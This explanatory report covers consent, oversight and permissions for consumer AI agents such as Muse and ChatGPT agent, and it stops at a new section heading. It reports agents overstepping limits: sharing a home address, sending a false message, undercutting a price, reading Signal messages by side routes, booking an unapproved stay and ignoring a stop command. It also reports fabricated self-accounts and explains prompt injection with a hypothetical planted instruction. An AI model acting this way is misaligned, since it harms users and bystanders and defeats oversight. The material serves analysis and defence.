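# Consent, oversight and liability when AI agents operate personal devices

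## What these agents are and how they reach a person's accounts

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task on a person's behalf, such as booking a trip or answering an email, without step-by-step instructions. A chatbot can draft the email. Ortutay explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that an agent can also read the incoming message, work out a reply and send it. Both run on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. An agent differs in that it runs its model in a loop, so it can keep taking steps when the user isn't looking, according to Grantham-Philips in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026).

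Since 2025, companies have sold such agents to consumers. Most are foundation agents, which are general-purpose agents that run on a large pretrained model and can work across many kinds of software. Many are also computer-use agents, which operate software as a person does, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Some foundation agents are not computer-use agents, such as one that handles mail only through a direct data link to the mail service. The provider is the company that offers the agent. The platform is the website, app or service on which the agent acts, such as a shop, a bank or a social network.

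### From Operator to the always-on agents

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for American subscribers to its Pro plan. Its rival Anthropic already had a computer-use system, which appears in the charts in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). But Operator was a consumer product, and OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) offered it for buying groceries, filling in forms and booking campsites. Operator handed the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details, and it declined banking transactions. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), it also paused on email sites whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

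On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent. OpenAI now marks the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated. ChatGPT Work followed in 2026. It handles longer jobs and has a desktop app that can use the files and programs on the user's computer, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

The agents of late 2026 can work while the user is away. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's X, went into beta in August. Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it keeps working after they close the app. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* that the agent will also make unprompted suggestions based on what it remembers, such as turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Most uses of Muse are free. OpenAI released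 dots on 29 September, only to paying customers. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users can reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a version of dots for billions of people "someday".

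Muse has the best-documented audience, and comparable counts for dots and Grok Bot do not seem to be public. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse. About a quarter of them use it on any given day, or around 2.5 million people. Internal figures that The Information reported in *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* a few weeks after the launch showed that just over 3 million people prompted it at least once a week. The set-up figure is therefore a poor guide to regular use, though even the smaller numbers are large for a product that was weeks old. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. In December, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union.

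### One task, step by step

Buying a pair of shoes, an example OpenAI used when it wrote Operator's safety rules, shows how such an agent works. The user types a request with a size and a price limit. The software around the model takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's context, the text and images the model works from. The model writes out some reasoning about what the image shows and what to do next, then issues one action, such as clicking at a point, typing words or scrolling down. A virtual mouse and keyboard perform the action, the page changes, and the software takes a new screenshot.

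The agent repeats this process for the search box, the results, the size menu and the checkout. It stops when the model marks the task as complete or needs something from the user, such as a password or confirmation of the order.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ based on its internal state hₜ (roughly, what it has kept from earlier steps), its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and the constraints c, here the size and the price limit. The observation is always partial. A window may open or a price may change between the screenshot and the click, so the click may land on something that was not there when the agent chose it.

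Agents also differ in their input. Some read the page's underlying structure, which lets them identify every button and field exactly. Others see only an image of the screen and must find small targets in it. Relying on the image can cause errors. The early version of Operator, for example, almost always read long strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses off the screen when it could have copied and pasted them, and it made mistakes doing so.

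There is a similar choice between having an agent act through clicks and having it send commands directly to a program. Clicks work on nearly any program, but a small error in position causes a misclick. A direct command replaces many clicks and often leaves a clearer log. However, a wrong command does more damage because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a single command can carry much wider authority.

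### Four ways in

The loop needs a machine to run on and a way to get past the login page. Providers have found four ways to supply these, which differ mainly in where the machine is and where the credentials are kept. Credentials include passwords, access tokens and session cookies (small files by which a site recognises a visitor who has already logged in).

| Way in | What the agent can see | Whose machine contacts the platform | Who holds the credentials |
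|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the user's own screen | Whatever is on the display, plus files and notifications if the operating system allows it | The user's | The user, on a machine where programs are already logged in |
| Logged-in browser on the user's machine | Pages in that browser, including any site with a live session | The user's | The user, in the browser's cookies and saved passwords |
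| Computer run by the provider in the cloud | Pages in the remote browser and files on the remote machine | The provider's | The provider's machine, once the user has logged in there |
| Connector | The data that the platform returns within the access the user chose | Usually the provider's | The provider, as a stored access token |

Controlling the user's own screen is the broadest of these methods. The agent works from screenshots, which capture everything visible, including any private message that appears during a task. The model normally runs on the provider's servers, so the screen's contents are sent there even though the clicks happen on the user's device.

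A browser gives an agent access to less than a whole desktop does, but many people bank, shop and read their email in one. Perplexity's Comet, released in July 2025, is a browser with a built-in agent. The agent needs no password for sites where the user is still logged in. Its requests reach the platform from the same machine and with the same cookies as the user's own. Whether an agent's requests come from the user's machine or from a data centre has turned out to matter in law.

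Operator established the cloud arrangement for consumers. The user takes over the remote browser to log in, and OpenAI says it collects nothing the user types during that time. Session cookies then stay in the remote browser for as long as each website's policy allows, unless the user clears them, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses*. With those cookies, the provider's machine can still access the account, even if the model never had the password.

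According to Meta, Muse keeps the passwords and other credentials that a user shares, as well as the session. It stores them in the virtual machine assigned to each user's agent, which is a walled-off computer in the cloud. Muse can use the credentials, but they stay hidden from it. For payments, Stripe's Link service generates a one-time card number so that the real card details stay hidden. Meta has also promised a version in which only the user holds the encryption key. In the standard version, users rely on Meta's design and assurances for protection against Meta itself.

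A connector lets an agent into an account through a stored access token instead of the screen. The user signs in with the platform once and approves a list of permissions, such as reading mail but not sending it. The platform then issues a token, which the agent presents with each later request. This is the tidiest of the four arrangements, because the platform can identify the caller as a program and refuse anything outside the list. It is also very fast. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account takes in the whole transaction history almost at once.

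Most current products combine several of these. ChatGPT agent already put a visual browser, a text browser, a command line, direct data access and connectors into one virtual computer, and the model chose the best tool for the task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. It could reach a Gmail inbox through the connector or through a browser window in which the user had logged in. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* describes both routes. Even if a user gives the mail connector read-only permission, the agent may still be able to send mail from a logged-in browser unless the provider enforces the limit there too.

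### How this differs from installing an app

Within the accounts it can enter, a foundation agent can do nearly everything the user can, including things that neither the user nor the provider anticipated. A weather app, by contrast, has only the functions its developers wrote, and it asks the phone for the few things it needs, such as a location. Muse can enter accounts that cover email, calendar, money, health and the smart home, according to SiliconANGLE. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list".

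An agent also does not do the same thing every time. When OpenAI launched Operator, it published a small set of repeated trials. In one, the agent had to find a London concert hall for 150 people at under £90 an hour. With a hint to check the site's filters and an exact end time, it succeeded in eight attempts out of ten. Without them, the same model succeeded in three attempts out of ten at the same task on the same website. Ten attempts is a small sample, and today's models are far more capable, so these rates are out of date, but agents' behavior still varies. In the autumn of 2026 Muse, while selling things online for a Toronto man named Matt Robb, gave a buyer his home address and appeared to suggest on another item that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. An ordinary program with a minimum-price field would have refused the lower figure every time, whereas an agent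 has to interpret the minimum like any other instruction.

The third difference is that an agent reads text written by strangers and may obey it. Prompt injection is text on a page or in a message that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Suppose a seller adds a line to a product description telling AI assistants to open the shopper's mailbox and forward the latest bank statement. A human shopper would ignore the line, but an agent that mistakes it for part of its task might forward the statement, without the seller having to break into any account or device.

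The weakness arises because the user's request, the shop's page and the stranger's sentence all reach the model in one stream, and nothing in it reliably marks which words carry the user's authority. Chen and colleagues call such environments "mixed-trust by default". Providers train their models to recognise and ignore injected instructions, which makes the models less likely to obey them but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI reported that Operator's model recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal test, but even a rare miss matters because an attacker can keep trying. Providers therefore add defences outside the model. Operator had a second model that could pause the task when something on the screen looked suspicious. On Muse's virtual machine, nothing goes out to the internet unless a separate agent, the Sentinel, approves it.

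How much harm a prompt injection can do depends on the agent's access. An agent that can read a person's private mail and also send mail can leak far more than one that can only read public web pages, but that combination of access also makes it useful as an assistant.

### The parties

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by source: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a website that tries to trick the agent. These categories are useful to engineers, but they leave out people who matter to questions of consent and liability.

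Every task involves a user, a provider and a platform, but the same company can fill more than one of these roles. Robb was selling through Facebook Marketplace, so Meta ran both the agent and the marketplace. When an agent runs on the user's own machine, the maker of the operating system is also involved, because that company decides what one program may learn about the others. On 2 October 2026, Apple announced extra controls on Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that gives a program access to a user's files (MacRumors, *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents*, 2026). Shortly before, a columnist had reported that Muse was monitoring the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta replied that this requires two separate opt-ins. Apple has much less control over an agent that runs in Meta's or OpenAI's cloud and enters an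 account through a connector.

Bystanders are people whose data or interests the agent affects but who never agreed to its use. Anyone who writes to a person with an agent can become a bystander. When an agent goes through an inbox, Rivera told Grantham-Philips, "it's also reading what your friends and family sent you".

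## What a user consents to when granting access

Consent is a person's informed, specific and revocable agreement to what others do with their data or in their name. A permission is a setting that allows or blocks a kind of access or action. Either can exist without the other, though people often confuse them because users often express consent by switching on a permission. If someone picks up their partner's unlocked phone and gives an agent access to the mailbox, they create a permission to which the phone's owner never consented. A user who tells an agent to read their mail has consented, even if the mail service refuses the connection.

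An instruction is what the user tells the agent to do, such as "sell my bicycle for at least $200". Delegation means letting the agent make some of the choices involved, such as which offer to accept. Even a short instruction to a foundation agent delegates many choices, because few users specify which questions from buyers the agent may answer or what it may reveal. The agent makes those choices itself, with whatever access its permissions allow. So a user can set a broad permission, give a narrow instruction and have little idea how much they have delegated.

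### The conditions for valid consent

Legal and ethical accounts of consent usually set four conditions. The person must know what they are agreeing to (informed), agree to something definite (specific), be able to refuse without undue disadvantage (freely given) and be able to change their mind (revocable).

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts these conditions into law. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, meaning the person the data describe, must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, the request must stand out and use plain language. The person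 may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but withdrawing does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. Consent is also suspect under Article 7 if the company requires it as a condition of service for data use that the service doesn't need.

The GDPR did not apply to the Muse cases below, which happened before the agent was available in the EU. It also covers only personal data, so it does not determine whether an agent may book a room in someone's name. Still, its four conditions for consent are a fair test of consent to an agent's actions too.

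A general-purpose agent strains them more than an ordinary app does. Specific consent needs a stated purpose, and the attraction of such an agent is that nobody has to list its purposes in advance. Refusing also has a price, which Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, express as an inequality:

I(Sₜ; Aₜ) ≤ I(Sₜ; Hₜ)

Sₜ is the state of the user's life at time t, Hₜ is everything the system has observed up to then, and Aₜ is the action it takes. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However good the model is, its actions can't reveal more about the user's situation than its observations do. For example, an agent without access to the calendar can't plan around a dentist appointment. Providers therefore have a reason to ask for more data apart from any commercial one. But the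 inequality sets only an upper limit, and more data may not help with the task.

Talebirad and colleagues treat consent as something the user keeps adjusting. After each action, the user can widen, narrow or close the channels through which the system observes them. A change is cooperative if it stays under the user's control and leaves them better off on reflection, and extractive if access or engagement grows without that benefit. On this view, a provider can't cite continued use as proof that the user trusts the agent. The evidence for the framework is thin, since it comes from one prototype with a single user.

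Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR lets a company use personal data, and providers will often prefer another. If a user asks an agent to order shoes, the provider can rely on its contract with the user to pass the name and address to the shop, because it can't carry out the order otherwise. For other purposes, such as preventing fraud, it may rely on legitimate interests, which can be its own or someone else's, as long as the interests of the person whose data it uses do not outweigh them. That person can then object. Most mailboxes also contain some data about health, religion or sex life. Neither ground is enough for such data, and the provider will usually need explicit consent.

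The provider's legal ground for using data changes what a complaint is about. If the provider relies on a contract, the "allow" button on a phone is only a technical setting, and pressing it isn't legal consent. A user who objects would then have to argue that the provider didn't need the data for the task, and whether the user agreed would matter much less.

### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026 and, as an experiment, let Muse deal with the buyers. Within a day a stranger turned up outside his house late at night, Grantham-Philips reported. Muse had accepted the stranger's offer, given out Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there and didn't know about any of this.

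Robb later learned that his pickup address was disclosed because he had granted "always allow" permissions when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, where he had entered the address. A user grants an "always allow" permission once, and it covers later actions without a new request. Robb had assumed that the agent would still check with him before it accepted an offer or shared the address.

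Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. When the Associated Press asked about the other item, on which Muse had apparently undercut Robb's minimum price, the company acknowledged the agent's error and did not comment further. Robb and the buyer made amends. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider using it again. He pointed out that the stranger could have arrived at the home of someone more vulnerable.

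### "The user pressed allow"

A defender of Muse could answer that Robb pressed "always allow" and so agreed to what followed. That argument needs five premises:

1. The user pressed "allow".
2. The user understood what the setting would let the agent do.
3. The action fell within what the user had understood.
4. A person who knowingly allows a kind of action agrees to every action of that kind.
5. The agreement was free, and it still stood when the agent acted.

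If all five hold, the user did agree to the action. Each of them can fail.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a user even pressed a button to grant access. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. One employee wrote that the agent had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones. A default involves no affirmative act, so it wouldn't count as consent under the GDPR. Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Both accounts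 could be true if users click through a setup screen without understanding what it covers, but then the second premise fails.

The label "always allow" also failed to make clear to Robb what he was permitting, even though it is about as plain as a label gets and he reviews gadgets professionally. The word "always" only describes how often the agent will ask. Robb would have needed to know that the agent would no longer ask before accepting offers or giving out his address.

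The third premise is about uses that the user didn't foresee. Paul worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, to find out how Muse could have reached the employee's messages. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone it took the text from notifications, and on an Apple laptop it combined the accessibility tools with screenshots. In both cases it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps and relied on permissions from the initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). Because the testers asked for the messages, their experiment shows what the access makes possible, but not how often Muse uses it unprompted. It also shows that a user who grants a permission so that an agent can click buttons can open up encrypted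 conversations they never had in mind.

The argument is strongest at its fourth premise. People often agree to kinds of action in advance. A bank customer who sets up a standing order for the rent agrees to each monthly payment, and an agent that asked about every click would save nobody any work. But a standing order specifies the payee and the amount, whereas Robb's permission specified only Marketplace, not what the agent could do there. Giving the address to a buyer after a deal is a normal step in a sale with pickup, so one can fairly argue that Robb agreed to it, or at least accepted the risk. The message that he was there is harder to defend, because someone who lets an agent send messages hasn't thereby agreed to false ones. The lower price went against Robb's express instruction, so his general permission can't count as consent to it.

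According to Constantin, a Meta employee's Muse agent booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. This is overreach, meaning that the agent did something beyond what the user asked for. Access to a travel account makes such a booking possible, but the employee had not decided to take the trip.

Nobody has to use Muse, so in one sense every user agrees freely, but this is less clear for someone who wants the agent without all of the access. Roberts told Paul that Muse needs to see and interact with people's computers in order to work for them. That is true of some tasks, but a grocery list doesn't require anyone's private messages, and a user who can only accept or refuse the whole package has not really chosen to share them. Users also can't withdraw a standing permission they have forgotten giving, and it remains in force.

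Pressing "allow" is therefore evidence of consent, and that evidence is stronger the more closely the request described what the agent then did. If the screen had read "Let Muse give your home address to buyers without checking with you?", the case against Robb would have been nearly complete. Paul notes that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions, but a clause on who bears a loss can't establish that the user agreed to the act that caused it.

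### The dispute over notifications on the Mac

In another case from September, the user and the provider disagree about whether the user gave any permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, accused Muse of monitoring his Mac notifications. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the integration "entirely opt-in" and named the two opt-ins, Full Disk Access in Apple's settings and the Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had granted neither.

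Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, tried to sort out the gaps in Aten's account. Aten wrote that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages and later found it enabled in Muse's settings. In a second column, he seemed to suggest that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. Heer thought this might point to a security flaw in macOS. A simpler possible explanation is that Muse had copied the messages while it had access.

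Independent tests support Meta on the technical point. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added test code to his own Mac app, which runs with the same freedom as Muse, and tried to open the Messages database. macOS refused without Full Disk Access. He then tried to reach the database by controlling another program that might already have access, but macOS showed a prompt, which he thought Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson, whom Heer cites, also tried to reproduce the events and concluded that if Muse really uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

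These tests concern the database, but in November, Paul's testers had Muse read Signal messages on a Mac by another route, through the accessibility and screenshot tools. Their result can't show what happened on Aten's machine two months earlier, but it does mean that Stone's two opt-ins are not the only way Muse can end up reading someone's private messages on a Mac.

Muse's explanation is of no use either. According to Reece, the agent had clearly made up its first account of reading notifications, and he found it very hard to reconstruct afterwards what had gone wrong. That difficulty is why the burden of proof in Article 7 matters. If the rule applied here, and Meta relied on consent, Meta would have to prove that Aten had consented and what he had consented to.

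### Apple's new controls

In a notice to developers on 2 October, Apple said that Full Disk Access largely bypasses the Mac's privacy controls so that backup programs can work. It said some developers were using this access in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Apple promised controls that would require "very explicit user action" to grant such access, and it expected the risks to grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. It named no company and gave no details.

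The details came on 16 November with the second beta, or test version, of macOS 27.3, and *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new steps. The user adds the app to a list by hand, and the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to folders that the user picks. To grant full access, the user must instead click "Bypass System Protections", then a separate red OK button for each type of data, then "Turn On Full Disk Access", and finally enter a password and confirm the change. A warning sign then stays beside the app in the settings.

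*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple also split a related permission, Device Control and Data Access, into two settings. Accessibility is for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override lets one app control others. Users can limit the override to particular apps or require an app to ask each time, and an indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another. Without these limits, an app can see every window, even in the background, and capture every keystroke, according to a warning on Apple's support page quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026). The split is relevant to the route that Paul's testers found on the Mac, where Muse had used accessibility tools for a purpose unrelated to disability.

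The update makes consent more specific, since users can now grant access to one folder and withhold the rest. It probably also makes consent better informed, because users can no longer grant full access without seeing what it includes. But they still have to guess what an agent needs. Tsai points out that macOS gives apps no way to declare which folders they require, so the developer must explain this elsewhere and send the user to the settings. Apple advises anyone who is unsure to contact the developer. Users also cannot let an app read files without letting it change them. Tsai quotes another developer who doubted that users would understand the consequences of the combinations they choose.

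The largest gap is that the changes apply only to new requests. Users who gave Muse full access in September still give it full access after the update, even though Apple had questioned whether they understood what they were granting.

Warnings also lose their effect when people see them too often. Pogorelec reports that early testers complained on Reddit about being unable to dismiss the new indicator, even for apps they had long trusted. Viticci expects experienced users to click through the screens and everyone else to use the folder limits. He thinks the limits may even help companies such as Meta and OpenAI, because people who don't trust an agent with the whole Mac can try it on a small part.

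Viticci and Heer also object that Apple's own assistant, Siri, has a comparable level of access without the same permission steps. According to Heer, users have to exclude the apps they want to keep from it. Heer doesn't believe Apple's aim is to protect Siri, but he worries that owners of operating systems could use privacy arguments to hold back competitors, and he would rather have lawmakers set such rules. The inconsistency also matters for consent, because an assistant from the maker of the operating system can expose the same messages as one from Meta.

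### People who never agreed

Apple acknowledged in its October notice that such access can compromise the privacy of the people with whom users communicate. Those people cannot give consent through a dialog on the user's Mac. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that people who don't use Muse may find their data in its memory with no way to opt out. According to Grantham-Philips, Meta has said that the agent learns about users and those they interact with from public information and from what users have "chosen to share". But a friend who writes to a user about her divorce has chosen to share it with that user, who then shares it with Muse.

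Bystanders had little control over their messages even before agents arrived. People have always shown letters to others, and messages have long passed through the computers of large companies. Heer points out that iCloud backups by default include a user's Messages history in a form that Apple can decrypt, so someone who turns on full encryption still depends on whether the people they write to have done the same. But a backup mostly sits unread until its owner needs it, while an agent searches the messages, draws conclusions from them and acts on the result, sometimes by writing back.

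Bystanders may also not know that they are writing to an agent. Robb's buyer travelled to a stranger's house late at night because of an arrangement an agent had made, and the agent then assured him that the seller was there. Robb could not have consented to this on the buyer's behalf, however carefully he had read the settings. Only the buyer could decide whether to deal with an agent, and he could not make that decision unless someone told him he was dealing with one.

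It is less clear whether Muse has exposed one person's data to another. Meta employees described messages about bank balances that weren't theirs, a childcare request they hadn't made and an offer to message a seller about a coffee table from a conversation one of them didn't recognise. Paul could not establish whether these details belonged to real people. Roberts said that many of the messages were hallucinations, invented by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Constantin reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave colleagues a possible cause, which was that built-in prompts push the agent to engage users between sessions and it seemed to make up messages in response. If so, no bystander's bank balance leaked, but the employees who received the messages could not tell whether the details were real.

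In the United States, people have begun to sue over AI products that listen to their conversations without their consent. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party to the conversation consents, so a user's consent can often be enough for both sides of a call. Under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, users can consent only for themselves, because all parties must consent before anyone records a confidential communication. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three suits that test these rules.

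*Chamberlain v. Granola* is the case that comes closest to involving a personal agent. Granola makes a meeting assistant that takes sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no visible bot joins the call. The plaintiff alleges that the company advertises the lack of a visible bot, and argues that people who don't know about a notetaker can't consent to it. Granola can notify the other participants, but only if the customer switches notices on. On some plans, it also allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, which participants without an account can't do. Federal law generally allows interception if one party consents, so the plaintiff relies on an exception for interception that serves a separate crime or tort, and cites the alleged breaches of California law to meet that requirement.

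In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent provided by SoundHound. She alleges that the company transcribed the call, collected her name and card details, and kept the information to improve its AI. She had been told that the call would be recorded, but not that a separate company with its own purposes was involved. Her lawyers argue that SoundHound was a third party to the call rather than just a tool of the restaurant, because its privacy policy describes using conversations to improve its services. A provider that trains its models on what an agent reads in users' accounts could face the same argument.

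In the third suit, *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs object that Google turned on features using its Gemini model by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. In July 2026 the court dismissed their complaint because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed, or explained how this had harmed them. It also found that they could not seek an injunction, since they were able to disable the features. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. Someone who writes to a Gmail user cannot disable the recipient's features, so the court's reason for ruling out an injunction would not obviously apply to a bystander. But a bystander could find it even harder to show what information was accessed and how this caused harm, because they will rarely be able to find out what an agent has read.

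None of these cases concerns an agent that operates a person's devices, and the claims are still allegations. Some of the rules might also not apply to an agent that reads a mailbox. One of the California provisions in the suits covers the interception of communications in transit, and an email that arrived a week ago is no longer in transit. An agent that picks up notifications as they come in, as Muse did on Android, comes closer to interception.

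A user can consent to what the provider does with their own data, including their side of a correspondence with other people. They can also reasonably use an agent to do what they could properly do themselves with a message, such as read, file or answer it. A friend who suggests dinner on Friday expects the recipient to check a calendar, and probably doesn't mind if software helps. But the user cannot agree on the friend's behalf to let the provider train a model on the message or build a profile of its sender. Nor can the user give the friend's consent where the law requires everyone's. The exceptions are when the user may lawfully speak for the other person, as a parent does for a small child, or when the other person has agreed.

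The EU's GDPR largely exempts private people who handle messages for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that supply the tools they use. An AI agent's provider therefore needs its own legal ground for using data from messages a friend has sent the user. The friend has neither consented nor signed a contract with the provider, so the remaining ground is usually legitimate interests. That ground isn't enough for health data, so if the friend has written about her cancer treatment, the provider has a legal problem that the user can't solve by changing settings.

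Messaging services can give messages some protection on both the sender's and the recipient's devices, while a sender can control only their own. Signal announced in November that it would, by default, block Apple's and Google's operating systems from taking screenshots of messages for their AI assistants (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*). It had taken similar steps against Microsoft the year before. The block is aimed at screenshots, though, and on Android Muse had read Signal messages from notifications.

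## How permissions are set and enforced

Signal's screenshot block works regardless of what the user has told the agent. Most limits on an agent instead start with the user and take effect through three steps, which Michael and Roesner (2026) call specification, derivation and enforcement in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In specification, the user states a rule. In derivation, software turns the rule into a form that it can compare with an action, such as a list of forbidden commands. In enforcement, something checks each action the agent tries to take and blocks it if it breaks the rule. An error at any step can let a forbidden action through, and the user usually sees only the first step.

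### Some ideas from computer security

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. An agent that sorts mail, for example, should be able to read and label messages but not access the user's bank account. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) pairs least privilege with complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access. Both are hard to achieve with a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows at the start of a task what access it will need. Some decisions also depend on facts that only the user knows. If someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, the agent may not be able to tell from the message whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger.

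Information flow control limits where data may go, instead of which commands the agent may use. The system gives each piece of data d and each tool t a label L, either low (public) or high (private), and lets the data reach the tool only if

L(d) ≤ L(t)

The agent may copy text from a public web page into the user's private notes, but not from a private email into a web search, whatever its reasons for moving the data. If the labels are correct and every route out goes through the check, an agent fooled by a prompt injection still can't send the user's bank statement to the attacker.

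Enforcement is deterministic if the same action under the same rule always gets the same result. In practice, ordinary program code looks up the command and refuses it if the rule forbids it. An automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. It can consider things that no list of commands covers, such as whether a message is an obvious duplicate. But it may judge the same action differently the next time, and text in an email can mislead both the reviewer and the agent.

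### "Tidy my inbox, but never delete or send"

If a user tells an agent not to send or delete any email, it is unclear whether the agent may move a message to the bin, since many mail services empty the bin after a month. Unsubscribing from a newsletter can involve sending an email, and accepting a meeting invitation notifies the organiser. A settings menu that lets the user block individual commands removes some of this doubt, but the user has to go through the list and know what each command does.

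Next, the system has to match the rule to the commands that the mail connector offers. A sensible translation might be:

- **Allow:** read, search, label, archive
- **Ask:** save a draft, unsubscribe, answer an invitation
- **Block:** move to bin, delete, empty bin, send, reply, forward

Suppose the connector also has a command for creating filters. A filter can forward every future message to another address or delete it on arrival, but the command's name contains neither "send" nor "delete". If the translated rule doesn't cover this command, the agent can break both halves of the rule without using a forbidden command.

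*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often a model makes such mistakes. The model used each tool's name, description and input format to classify its consequences, such as deleting or sending. Three people had independently labelled 120 tools. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched the human labels for the main action 90% of the time, but it found the complete set of actions for only 69%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. When applied using the model's labels, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Referring doubtful cases to the user cut that to 11% but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The error rate for an ordinary mailbox may be lower, because Yan picked many ambiguous and high-stakes tools. But Yan did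 not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which could raise it.

One remedy is to show the user the translation. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a user can ask in plain words to let the agent see their July appointments, and a model turns the request into a formal permission that the user can correct before it takes effect. This helps users catch a wrong month more than it helps them notice something missing from the list, such as the filter command.

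Even a correct translation needs something to enforce it. The inbox rule could fail in a different way with each of the usual arrangements:

| What enforces the rule | What should happen when the agent tries to delete a message | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | It follows the instruction and holds back | It loses track of the instruction, and nothing else stops it |
| The mail service | It refuses, because the access token doesn't cover deletion | The token covers labelling and deletion together |
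| An automated reviewer | It compares the deletion with the request and blocks it | It decides that "tidy" implied permission, or text in the message misleads it |
| Fixed program code | It finds the command on the blocked list and refuses | The list is incomplete, or the agent takes a route that the code doesn't watch |
| The user | A confirmation appears, and the user declines | The user approves without reading |

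Relying on the agent alone to enforce permissions is the weakest arrangement. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Fixed code would have blocked each deletion, but only on the route it controls. It may control the connector but not the logged-in browser.

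A correct rule can also fail because of timing, since an agent often gets approval first and acts later. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product then did, although nothing had changed in between. This would be like a user approving the archiving of 40 messages in the inbox and the agent archiving 400. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority again when the action takes effect.

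### Twenty-one proposed systems

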